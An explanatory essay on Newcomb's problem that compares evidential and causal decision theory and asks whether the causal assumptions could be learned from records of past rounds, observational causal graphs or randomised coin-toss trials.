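# Can causal decision theory be learned from data in Newcomb-style problems with predictors?

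## Newcomb's problem and what there is to learn

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. On the standard account, the agent lists its possible acts and the possible states of the world, assigns a value (a utility) to each combination of act and state, and weights those values by probabilities. It should then perform the act with the highest weighted average, or expected utility. Most theorists accept this much but disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of a state given that the agent performs the act, so an act can score well merely by indicating something good. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an act gets no credit for good things that it indicates but does not help to produce.

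In everyday life the two rules usually recommend the same action. Studying for an exam, for example, is both a sign that one will pass and a cause of passing. Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the rules conflict. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed about it ever since. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39% favoured the causal answer and 31% the evidential one.

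The causal answer depends on the claim that the agent's choice has no effect on the earlier forecast. People ordinarily check causal claims against data. Could an agent check this one, and if it did, would that amount to learning CDT?

### The boxes and the predictor

An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and forecast which the agent would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

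| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is right about 99 in 100 of the people who take one box and 99 in 100 of those who take both. If 99 in every 100 people take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody is also 99% accurate overall, but every one-boxer gets nothing and the conflict disappears. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Radford Neal (2026), therefore makes equal accuracy for the two groups part of the problem's definition.

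Neal states several other conditions that most writers leave implicit. Nobody can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them, and the agent has ample time to think afterward. The agent cares only about the money and plays once, so it has no reputation to build. It also knows nothing about itself that suggests the predictor is more or less accurate with it than with others. Neal illustrates this last condition with a philosophy graduate student who knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student, and that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. She can therefore no longer rely on the 99% figure, and under both EDT and CDT she should take the $1,000.

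### Two formulas

Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state (here, what the forecast was) and *u(a, s)* for the payout in the table, treating dollars as utility. EDT scores an act by

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states and P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act. CDT scores it by

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s),

where do(a) means that something sets the act from outside, so that its usual causes no longer influence it.

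The evidential sums are short:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected value of taking one box under EDT is $979,000 higher than that of taking both. Neal calculates that, for these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

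For CDT, setting the act does not change the forecast, so P(s | do(a)) = P(s). Let *q* be the agent's probability that the forecast was one-boxing. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any value of *q*, so the agent does not need to know *q* or the predictor's accuracy to choose.

An early version of the causal formula appears in a 1972 letter by Robert Stalnaker, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). Stalnaker proposed weighting outcomes by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do this, that would happen", instead of by a conditional probability. He wrote that when an act is evidence for a good state but doesn't contribute to it, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for acting. Later versions dropped the conditionals and included the causal facts in the description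 of the states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, these versions make the same recommendation in Newcomb's problem, so the choice between them matters little here. The version with do(a) has the advantage that statisticians already use it to infer causes from data.

### Dominance, and the wealth of one-boxers

The simplest argument for taking both boxes doesn't use probabilities. The forecast has already been made, so the agent is already in one column of the table or the other, and in either column two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates*. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wishes the agent well. Whatever she saw, she would signal "take both". The agent knows this in advance, so it hardly needs to wait for her signal.

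Dominance reasoning works only if the states are independent of the acts, though. A student who argues that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she would have more fun not studying, has overlooked that studying changes which of the two happens. EDT takes independence to mean that the act gives no evidence about the state, while CDT takes it to mean that the act has no influence on the state. In Newcomb's problem the act is evidence about the forecast but doesn't influence it, so each side can accuse the other of the student's mistake. Relabelling the states doesn't settle the dispute. If the states are "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", taking one box pays $1,000,000 or $0 and taking two pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. But since the forecast has already been made, the act determines whether it is right, which gives a causal theorist grounds for rejecting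 those states.

One-boxers answer all this with a taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They average $990,000 each, while two-boxers average $11,000. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied for the two-boxers that they never had the choice of a million, because the predictor had already reserved the riches for people it expected to choose irrationally. Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, strengthens the reply with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people also tend to take one box, one-boxers will again be richer on average, but nobody would conclude that a green-eyed person should leave the $1,000 behind.

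The parallel is good, but it will not persuade a convinced evidentialist, because people know their eye colour before they choose and so learn nothing about the box from choosing. Lewis himself thought the exchange was a standoff. On the evidential conception of rationality, firmly expecting one act to be richly rewarded is enough to make it the rational act, so an evidentialist cannot grant, and does not need to grant, that the predictor foreseeably rewards irrationality.

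### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The usual graph for Newcomb's problem explains the predictor's success by a common cause, the agent's disposition, which produces the act and which the predictor somehow detects:

Disposition → Forecast → Payout

Disposition → Act → Payout

In Newcomb's problem, neither the act nor the forecast causes the other, so the causal graph has no arrow between them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) starts with this graph before refining it. The act and the forecast are still correlated because they have a common cause, as a falling barometer and a storm do.

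An intervention on the act, in the account that Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, gives, severs it from all its usual causes and forces it to take a particular value. In the graph that means rubbing out the arrow from disposition to act and leaving every other arrow in place. With *d* for the disposition and *f* for the forecast, the two probabilities become

P(f | a) = Σ P(d | a) × P(f | d),

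P(f | do(a)) = Σ P(d) × P(f | d) = P(f).

They differ in one factor, the probability of the disposition behind the act. This is P(d | a) for someone who *observes* the act, because they revise their opinion of the disposition, and P(d) for someone who *sets* the act, because they learn nothing about the disposition by doing so.

Suppose half the population is disposed to take one box and half to take two, everyone acts as disposed, and the predictor reads dispositions correctly 99% of the time. An onlooker who sees someone take one box can infer that person's disposition and put the chance of $1 million at 99%. If instead something forces a randomly chosen person to take one box, that person is equally likely to have either disposition, and the chance of $1 million is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 50%. CDT therefore values taking one box at $500,000 and taking two at $501,000. If nine in ten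 people were disposed to take one box, the values would be $892,000 and $893,000, still $1,000 apart.

If we remove the common cause from the graph and add an arrow from act to forecast, as though the choice determined the earlier forecast, then P(f | do(a)) equals P(f | a), the causal sums become $990,000 and $11,000, and CDT takes one box. CDT's choice therefore depends on the graph, which is a claim about the world. When the graph has no arrow from act to forecast, CDT takes both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that causal theorists can still concede that an agent who saw the problem coming would do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box. The original graph explains why, because it has an arrow from disposition to forecast.

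Some have thought that the whole dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists comes down to causal facts of this sort. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), trace it to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. In a passage that Reuben Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, they add that the two sides share the same norms, but causal theorists believe that an intervention occurs when someone decides and evidential theorists believe that none does.

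That would make the dispute empirical, but it is hard to accept as a description of CDT. Schwarz objects that it seems to credit agents with a freedom from prior causes that almost nobody ascribes to robots, which also face decisions. It also conflicts with the stipulation in Newcomb's problem that the predictor is right 99% of the time. If decisions cut the arrow from disposition to act, a predictor that works by reading dispositions would do no better than chance on people who decide. A causal theorist does better to treat do(a) as a way of *supposing* an act, and to admit that actual decisions have causes like anything else. But why one should suppose acts in that way, rather than evidentially, is again a normative question.

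### What "learning CDT" could mean

An agent that has learned CDT might have established that CDT is the right standard of choice, or only picked up the habit of choosing what CDT recommends. Or it might have found out that its act does not affect the forecast, which must be true for CDT to recommend taking both boxes. Each of these requires different evidence, and an agent can do any one of them without the others.

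Learning that an act has no influence on the forecast does not settle which standard of choice is right. An EDT agent can be certain that its act has no such influence and still compute $990,000 for one-boxing against $11,000 for two-boxing, because its formula does not distinguish causal influence from correlation. Records of payouts do not settle the question either. Wells remarks that there is no need to test empirically whether evidential choosers end up richer, since that follows from the description of the problem; the camps differ over what explains it. Nor can anyone observe what the other act would have paid. A one-boxer can count the $1,000 she left in the clear box, but saying that she would have had it *on top of* the million assumes the causal claim that the opaque box would have held the same sum if she had taken both. For this reason, Caspar Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what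 has worked well in the past*, allows that decision theories may be untestable. Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers rank the theories without defining good performance. On the measure he proposes, the winner depends on whether an agent's decision theory itself influences the forecast.

An agent's habit shows in its behaviour, but one choice is not enough to identify it. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes, and so does an agent that grabs everything within reach. We can tell them apart by changing the problem so that the predictor fills the opaque box only after seeing which act the agent performs. The CDT agent then takes one box, while the grabber still takes both and gets $1,000. Practice does not necessarily teach an agent to follow CDT. Oesterheld shows that an agent that simply repeats whatever has paid well in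 similar problems ends up choosing as EDT does.

That leaves the causal fact, which looks the most like something an agent could learn from data. Textbook presentations simply stipulate it. In Schwarz's chapter, the agent is certain that its choice has no causal influence on the boxes, and Neal's participants believe that they know everything about the setup apart from the forecast. Sjölander points to a related habit in the research literature of taking the agent's degrees of belief for granted without saying how they relate to the objective facts. This is reasonable for working out what follows from a given set of beliefs, but it leaves out how an agent that had not been told the order of events, or that doubted what it was told, could come to believe that there is no arrow from act to forecast. Philosophers have raised such doubts. Neal cites McKay, who wondered whether a person facing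 an apparently perfect predictor might have reason to think that the choice does influence the past, and Schmidt, who argued that such a case is best viewed as backward causation.

A small doubt about whether the act affects the forecast is enough to change CDT's recommendation. Stalnaker's letter describes a man who cannot tell whether smoking causes cancer or an inherited disposition causes both, and who gives each hypothesis an even chance. CDT has him average over the two. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can likewise give probability *c* to the hypothesis that its act fixes the forecast, with the usual 99% reliability, and the remainder to a common cause. One-boxing is better by $979,000 if the act fixes the forecast and worse by $1,000 if it does not, so it has the higher causal expected utility when *c* exceeds 1 in 980. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes only if the agent is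 at least about 99.9% sure that its act does not affect the forecast.

The evidence CDT needs is harder to get than the evidence EDT needs. MacDermott and colleagues observe that for EDT it is enough to record what similar agents did when they faced the problem and what they received. CDT needs the payouts that follow when an intervention sets the act. A randomised trial can in principle supply these, provided that whoever assigns the acts is outside the system and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment.

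## Reading a record of past choices and forecasts

Suppose an agent about to play has a list of 1,000 earlier rounds, showing what each player did and what the predictor had forecast. The players made their own choices rather than having them assigned in an experiment. If the agent is unwilling to take the description of the problem on trust, how much of that description can it confirm from the list?

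### Accuracy for each act

Descriptions of Newcomb's problem often give a single figure for the predictor's accuracy. MacDermott and colleagues, for instance, describe a predictor "who has been right in 99% of previous cases". The following record fits that description.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 990 | 0 | 100% |
| Took two boxes | 10 | 0 | 0% |

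This predictor forecast one-boxing every time, and it was right 990 times because 990 players happened to take one box. Like the earlier predictor that always forecasts two-boxing, it didn't need to know anything about the players. The opaque box was full in every round, so players who took both boxes got $1,001,000 and the others got $1,000,000. On this evidence, an EDT agent would take both boxes too.

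With these payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing when the probability of a one-box forecast is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, because that difference times $1,000,000 must exceed the $1,000 in the clear box. Equivalently, the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and its accuracy for two-boxers must add up to more than 1.001. If the forecasts don't depend on the player, this sum is always 1, whatever the predictor's overall accuracy.

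Overall accuracy can also understate a predictor's skill. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts whatever the majority of the player's category does. It is right 87% of the time, hardly better than the 85% it would get by always forecasting two boxes. But it correctly forecasts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. These rates add up to 1.63, so EDT takes one box.

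In a 1992 experiment that Neal discusses, the psychologists Shafir and Tversky reported accuracy in the right form, separately for each choice. They told 40 participants that a program had analysed their earlier answers, and that 92% of people who took only the opaque box had found the 250 points in it, against 17% of those who took both. The program was fictitious, but 65% of the participants took one box. The experimenters later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks this probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. An agent that searches its own record for patterns could overstate their accuracy in the same way.

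Now suppose that the agent's record looks like this.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 495 | 5 | 99% |
| Took two boxes | 5 | 495 | 99% |

If acts and forecasts were independent, each cell would hold about 250 players, so luck can't plausibly explain these figures. The agent can conclude that act and forecast were correlated in these rounds, far more strongly than is required for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

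It does need the complete list. Suppose it had heard only from the players who won at least $1,000,000, perhaps because only they gave interviews. It would then know of 495 one-boxers and 5 two-boxers, all of whom the predictor had expected to take one box. These proportions match the earlier table, so a highly skilled predictor would look like one that always makes the same forecast.

### One table, three causal graphs

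The correlation between act and forecast has several possible explanations. The act might somehow have influenced the forecast. The forecast might have influenced the act, for example if players could see into the opaque box before choosing. Or a common cause, such as the player's disposition, might have produced both. With suitable probabilities, each of these causal graphs yields exactly the same table.

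| Graph | Numbers that reproduce the record | Chance of a one-box forecast if something sets the act to one-boxing | CDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act → Forecast | Half the players take one box; the forecast matches the act 99% of the time | 99% | One box |
| Forecast → Act | Half the forecasts are of one-boxing; the act matches the forecast 99% of the time | 50% | Two boxes |
| Act ← Disposition → Forecast | Half the players are disposed to take one box and all act as disposed; the forecast matches the disposition 99% of the time | 50% | Two boxes |

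On each of the three graphs, the two cells where act and forecast agree each have a probability of 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.495, and the other two each have a probability of 0.005. Statisticians call such graphs observationally equivalent. Even a million rounds of the same kind would give the agent no reason to prefer one graph over another, because the data would be equally probable on all three. The extra rounds would only make its estimates of these probabilities more precise.

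A mixture of causal explanations also fits the table of past choices and forecasts. For example, the act might fix the forecast in 10% of rounds, while a common cause accounts for the rest. That share is far above the 1 in 980 at which CDT switches to one box, and the agent cannot rule it out from the table.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the paradox to this kind of ambiguity. They argue that the two conflicting recommendations presuppose different Bayes nets, or graphs of probabilistic dependence, linking the choice to the prediction. According to Neal, one of their readings makes the prediction statistically independent of the choice. He objects that this discards the predictor's skill, which defines the problem. The agent's record supports his objection because it rules out independence, but it does not help the agent answer the causal question.

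### What a third variable could add

With two variables, the agent can learn only whether and how they are dependent, and any of the three graphs can explain what it finds. A third variable gives it more relationships to compare.

Suppose that in another 1,000 rounds, after the predictor had filled the boxes, half the players came across a leaflet arguing for two-boxing. Of the 500 who read it, 200 took one box, compared with 250 of the 500 who didn't see it. If the act fixes the forecast with 99% reliability, the predictor should have made about 201 one-box forecasts for the readers and 250 for the others. If the forecast came from a disposition that players had before they saw the leaflet, or if the forecast influences the act, there should be about 250 for each half. Counting the one-box forecasts in each group could therefore provide evidence against an arrow from act to forecast.

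To tell the two remaining graphs apart, the agent would need something that disturbs only the forecast, such as a fault in the predictor's equipment. If forecasts influence acts, players' choices should shift when the fault occurs. But CDT takes both boxes on either graph, so the agent doesn't need to know which one is correct.

Computer programs that search data for causal graphs rely on comparisons like these. The standard methods make three assumptions, including the *causal Markov condition* and *faithfulness*. The causal Markov condition states that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its own effects. Without this condition, the match between acts and forecasts would not need a causal explanation. Faithfulness is the assumption that causal influences do not exactly cancel. If the predictor leaned towards one-box forecasts for leaflet readers by just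 enough to make up the difference, both halves would show 250 even though the act influenced the forecast.

The remaining assumption is that there are *no hidden common causes*. Sjölander's models require the unexplained influences on different variables to be independent, so anything that affects two of them must appear in the model. This assumption is awkward in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor succeeds by finding out what makes people choose as they do. If people who pick up leaflets tend to be those the predictor recognises as two-boxers, readers will have fewer one-box forecasts than non-readers. The agent might then wrongly conclude that acts influence forecasts.

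Measuring the common cause, each player's disposition, may not be enough to tell whether the forecast follows the disposition or the act. If everybody acts exactly as disposed, the agent will never find two players with the same disposition who acted differently, so it cannot separate the two.

In *Decision*, Richard Jeffrey similarly asks what would show that a person thinks one of two correlated events promotes the other, rather than that a third event promotes both. He looks for the answer in how the person's probabilities change. Suppose a player reads the leaflet and becomes surer that she will take both boxes, but no surer that the opaque box is empty. She evidently doesn't think that her choice promotes the forecast.

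### The order of events

Most people would reject the arrow from act to forecast without looking for leaflets, because the forecast came first. The table does not record that order, and even if it included dates, the agent would still have to assume that causes never come after their effects. Sjölander leaves the arrow out of his graph because he considers such an effect "logically impossible". CDT does not need a claim that strong, since the calculation in the previous section showed that an agent about 99.9% sure that its act does not affect the forecast will take both boxes.

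The record would look the same if the predictor secretly changed the contents of the box after watching the player choose, and the choice would then affect the contents by ordinary forward causation. McKay, whose doubts about backward causation Neal cites, ended up considering this kind of cheating instead. To guard against suspicion of cheating, Shafir and Tversky had participants state their choice to the person in charge, so that the program could not alter its guess. Seals, witnesses and time stamps can also give the agent evidence that nobody tampered with the boxes. But the agent's belief that a present choice cannot change what somebody sealed yesterday comes from its wider knowledge of the world, and it would hold that belief just as firmly if the record were empty.

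Sjölander also leaves out the arrow from forecast to act, again based on the description of the problem, which says that players do not know the forecast when they choose. Without either arrow, the causal Markov condition requires a common cause of forecast and act. Sjölander's graph has two candidates: the player's background characteristics and the decision theory the player follows.

### Two ways to average the winnings

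Since the agent knows how the boxes pay, it can work out what every player in the record won.

| | Took one box | Took two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: one box | $1,000,000 (495 players) | $1,001,000 (5 players) |
| Forecast: two boxes | $0 (5 players) | $1,000 (495 players) |
| All rounds, average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Evidential theorists point to the bottom row, where one-boxers are $979,000 ahead. Causal theorists compare players who faced the same forecast, and in both of those rows two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 99% of the one-boxers, but only 1% of the two-boxers, faced a full box.

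The $1,000 differences within each forecast follow from the payment rules, so the agent could have written them down before seeing any rounds, and they are not empirical support for CDT. They would be the same if the act fixed the forecast. In that case, holding the forecast fixed would repeat the student's mistake in arguing against studying.

Spiegler (2025), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, models decision-makers who control for the wrong variables when they estimate the effects of their actions from observational data. Their choices then alter the correlations they learn from. The same could happen here, since players who read the record and change their habits will produce a different record for the next reader.

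### Which past players are like the agent

All these figures are averages, but the agent wants to know about its own round. Sjölander observes that EDT and CDT, as theorists usually define them, both maximise averages over a population. He proposes a "personal decision theory", in which an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff for that particular agent. An agent with correct beliefs about its own case would already know what was in the opaque box, and in Newcomb's problem it would take both boxes. An agent that has only the record must decide whose rounds resemble its own.

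Some contributors to an online forum on rationality argued that nobody can solve a decision problem without learning a causal model from data. On this view, it makes no sense to stipulate a correlation between an agent's choice and something else before working out what the agent's decision theory will choose. If a brain lesion made everyone who had it jump into a volcano, and nobody else ever jumped, someone deciding by careful calculation would have no reason to treat their own jump as another case of the lesion, since the people in the record did not decide that way. Others called this error selection bias. People who throw away expensive things are more often rich than people who don't, but a person considering whether to throw away a watch is not a random draw from those who have done it.

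Opponents replied that a decision problem normally supplies the model, and that finding out what is true and deciding what to do are separate tasks. They added that the appeal to selection bias would also discredit sound inferences. Even if every recorded fall from a cliff had involved a drunk person, a sober person should still expect a fall to be fatal. In another of their examples, doctors give a powerful HIV treatment mainly to very ill patients, so treated patients die more often than untreated ones. To compare only similar patients, a doctor must know which similarities matter, and that requires some idea of what leads to treatment and what leads to death.

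Separating the tasks is a fair defence of textbook problems, but it is little use to an agent that has a record of 1,000 rounds and no model. That agent already has to rely largely on causal judgements to decide which players are comparable.

Neal illustrates how this choice can matter with a new philosophy graduate student who used to be a military intelligence officer. A predictor could be right about 99% of philosophy graduate students and still have no skill at predicting the few with her background. If she thinks she is atypical in this respect, she cannot assume that the predictor is 99% accurate for her. This kind of doubt is more plausible when the predictor is less accurate. At 90% accuracy, a player might belong to an unusual tenth of the population that the predictor gets wrong, but at 99.99% only one person in 10,000 could be such an exception.

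However, knowing one's category does not always remove the correlation between choice and forecast. Neal considers a predictor that sorts people into two categories, containing 80% and 20% of the population, and is right about 70% of one-boxers and 70% of two-boxers. A player knows her category but not how common one-boxing is in either. Her own choice is therefore evidence of what people in her category do, and so of the forecast. Starting from uniform priors, she should put the predictor's chance of being right about her at 71.7% if she is in the larger category and 63.1% if she is in the smaller one, whichever act she performs. Both figures are well above 50.05%, so a player who follows EDT still takes one box.

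How much evidence the player's act gives about the opaque box depends on what the predictor knows that the player does not. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, analyses a predictor that has all the player's information and possibly more. The predictor calculates the probability that she will take one box and fills the opaque box with that probability. If its additional information is useless, its probability is the same as hers, so her act gives her no evidence about the box and two-boxing has the higher conditional expectation. One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation if the predictor is nearly omniscient.

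A predictor needs only a very slight advantage in information for one-boxing to come out ahead. If a player thinks she is equally likely to choose either act, and *v* is the variance of the predictor's probability as she sees it, then the chance of a full box is 0.5 + 2*v* given one-boxing and 0.5 − 2*v* given two-boxing. One-boxing comes out ahead when 4*v* × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, which requires a standard deviation of only about 1.6 percentage points.

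### When EDT can imitate causal reasoning

EDT can often reach the same conclusions as CDT by conditioning on confounders, which are common causes of the act and the outcome. Vassend calls this approach sophisticated EDT and illustrates it with a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers overall, but not when the comparison is limited to people with the gene or to people without it. An agent that holds the gene fixed will therefore smoke if it enjoys smoking. The "tickle defence" gets the same result by conditioning on a felt urge to smoke instead of the gene.

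Neal's predictor is an example of this in Newcomb's problem. It forecasts that a player will do what most people in the player's category do. In 1,000 rounds, it would produce these figures.

| Category | Took one box | Took two boxes | Forecast for every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger (800 players) | 40 | 760 | Two boxes |
| Smaller (200 players) | 110 | 90 | One box |

One-boxers win about $733,000 on average and two-boxers about $107,000. But an agent that knows which category it is in can be certain whether the opaque box is full (the smaller category) or empty (the larger one). In either case, EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

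If an agent does not know its category, EDT has it use its act as evidence about the category. Of the 150 one-boxers, 110 are in the smaller category, so the chance of a full box given one-boxing is 73%. Of the 850 two-boxers, 90 are in that category, so the chance given two-boxing is 11%. CDT uses the size of the smaller category, 20%, for both acts, so it values one-boxing at $200,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. A CDT agent that knows the causal graph can therefore calculate these values from a record that includes the confounder, even if it does not know its own category. EDT can match CDT's answer here only if the agent also knows its category.

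Vassend argues that conditioning on confounders sometimes fails even when nothing is hidden. Suppose someone owns a computer that works properly in two weeks out of three, and has no idea how to repair it. It seems obvious that leaving the computer alone will not change its chance of working, and that tinkering will lower it. But these claims cannot both be true if "will not change" means in EDT that the conditional and unconditional probabilities are equal, because the unconditional probability is an average of the probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely the act is. If the computer's chance of working is 2/3 when the owner leaves it alone and 1/3 when he tinkers, and he is 10% likely to tinker, then the unconditional chance is about 63%, which is less than 2/3. Conditioning on a confounder cannot help because there is none in this case. CDT avoids the difficulty because it uses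 one distribution for the undisturbed computer and derives others for the interventions.

An evidentialist can reasonably answer that the owner left the computer alone in every week he observed, so two-thirds is the frequency of good weeks *given* no interference. EDT can use that figure as a conditional probability and correctly recommend leaving the computer alone. Vassend replies that the owner then cannot simply match his unconditional expectation to the observed frequency, because that expectation must also reflect how likely he is to tinker. This is awkward, but it does not affect EDT's recommendation, because EDT's formula uses only the conditional probabilities.

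His other argument is harder to answer. If evidential theorists may choose their conditional probabilities however they like, they can set the probability of cancer given smoking equal to the probability of cancer given do(smoking), which is mathematically allowed and removes the difference between the two theories. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that interventional probabilities can themselves count as a kind of conditional probability. Vassend concludes that there is a real dispute only if evidential theorists say which conditional probabilities the evidence justifies. For the agent with the 1,000 rounds, the observed frequencies suggest a 99% chance of a full box after one-boxing and a 1% chance after two-boxing. To replace both with 50%, the agent would already have to know that its act does not influence the forecast.

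## Randomising the choice

An agent could acquire that knowledge by tossing a coin to make its choice. The predictor examines the agent, makes its forecast and fills the boxes as usual, and a referee seals the forecast and the boxes. The agent then tosses a fair coin, taking one box on heads and both on tails. After many rounds, the referee opens the forecasts and counts how many match what the agent did.

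Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, imagines a trial of this kind, in which a random device assigns each agent to one-box or two-box. He expects any reasonably realistic predictor to fail badly, because it cannot foresee random choices. A seer who somehow knew what the device would do would still be right, and the one-boxers would still get rich.

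### Why a coin identifies a cause

The players who picked up the leaflets in the previous section might have been those the predictor already recognised as two-boxers. Deciding by coin toss avoids this problem, because a player's disposition doesn't affect how the coin lands. Schwarz describes a medical trial that works in the same way. People in the treatment group take the treatment because someone pays them to, and the payment is unrelated to how much they generally care about their health. If they do better than the others, their concern for their health cannot be the explanation.

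The formulas for P(f | a) and P(f | do(a)) are the same except that the first uses P(d | a) and the second uses P(d), where *d* is the disposition behind the act. When a coin fixes the act, the act carries no information about the disposition, so P(f | a) equals P(f | do(a)). The referee can therefore estimate P(f | do(a)) by counting forecasts, without measuring anybody's disposition or even knowing that dispositions matter. The method requires only that whatever determines the toss is unconnected to whatever determines the forecast.

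The coin should also be fair. If it lands heads 80% of the time, a predictor that always forecasts one-boxing will be right in 80% of rounds. With a fair coin, a predictor that is ignorant of the toss will be right half the time on average, whatever pattern its forecasts follow. The match rate then reveals the size of the effect:

match rate = ½ + ½ × [P(one-box forecast | do(one box)) − P(one-box forecast | do(two boxes))].

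Neal gives an example in which weighted coins could mislead an investigator. Half the players toss a coin that selects one box with probability 0.8, and the other half toss one that selects it with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart but cannot foresee any individual toss, so it forecasts the more likely act for each player. It is right for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, so it appears to be good at foreseeing acts. But everyone in a group gets the same forecast, however their coin lands. A player who has settled on the 0.8 coin can work out that the opaque box is full, and that the predictor is certain to be right if her coin selects one box and certain to be wrong if it selects two.

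Players must also obey the coin. Suppose the predictor reads dispositions with 99% reliability, and players ignore the coin in a fifth of the cases where it goes against their disposition. The forecasts will then match the acts about 60% of the time, even though the acts don't influence the forecasts. Comparing the forecasts with the tosses instead of the acts fixes this. The match rate is then 50%, because disobedience cannot change how the coin landed.

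### Twenty rounds

If the predictor cannot foresee the coin, each round has a one-half chance of a match, so the chance of 20 matches in 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576. Even 15 or more matches would occur only about 2% of the time. A predictor that foresees 99% of tosses would get all 20 right about 82% of the time. A short trial is therefore enough to distinguish these two predictors.

How much 20 matches should change an agent's beliefs depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose it thought the odds were a million to one against the predictor being able to foresee the coin, and that luck was the only other possible explanation. After 20 matches, it should think the two about equally likely. After 40, it should be nearly certain that the explanation isn't luck. But most people would start out thinking cheating much more likely than foresight, and 20 matches don't favour foresight over cheating.

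### When the matches fall to half

Suppose half the players are disposed to take one box, and 1,000 rounds give exactly the results expected if the predictor detects players' dispositions but has no information about the coin.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (one box) | 250 | 250 | $500,000 |
| Tails (two boxes) | 250 | 250 | $501,000 |

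The act made no difference to the forecast, but a trial of this size could establish this only roughly. A single extra full box among the 500 heads players would raise their average by $2,000, twice the advantage of two-boxing. With these payoffs, CDT recommends taking one box if doing so raises the chance of a one-box forecast by more than 0.1 percentage points, which corresponds to a match rate of 50.05%. The referee would need nearly four million rounds to estimate the match rate to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence.

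The trial can rule out larger effects much sooner. One mixture in the previous section that fitted the record had the act fixing the forecast in 10% of rounds. It would produce matches in about 55% of coin rounds, and 1,000 rounds would usually be enough to detect it. If the clear box held $100,000 instead of $1,000, an effect would have to exceed 10 percentage points to change CDT's recommendation, and about 400 rounds would be enough. But with the standard payoffs, an agent that takes both boxes after a trial of ordinary length still relies on its general belief that acts do not have small effects on sealed boxes.

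EDT and CDT agree within the trial. The box is as likely to be full after heads as after tails, so the evidential values are also $500,000 for heads and $501,000 for tails, and an EDT agent that has let the coin decide should hope for tails.

Nozick blocked this experiment in a note to his original article, where he added that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the player will randomise. Neal considers this unmotivated, and compares it to a rule that withholds the million from anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. Even under Nozick's rule, the comparison between heads and tails would be sound. Heads players would receive nothing and tails players $1,000, so the difference would be the same as before. But using the coin would change what was in the opaque box, so the referee could no longer use coin rounds to estimate how often other players find the million.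 Price cites Nozick's rule as a case where a random mechanism disturbs what it is supposed to measure.

### Does the result carry over to deliberate choices?

A one-boxer can accept this result but deny that it bears on Newcomb's problem. The problem requires a predictor that correctly predicts 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. In the coin rounds it correctly predicted half of each group, so those players were not facing Newcomb's problem. Players who choose for themselves are still predictable, and the one-boxers among them still average $990,000.

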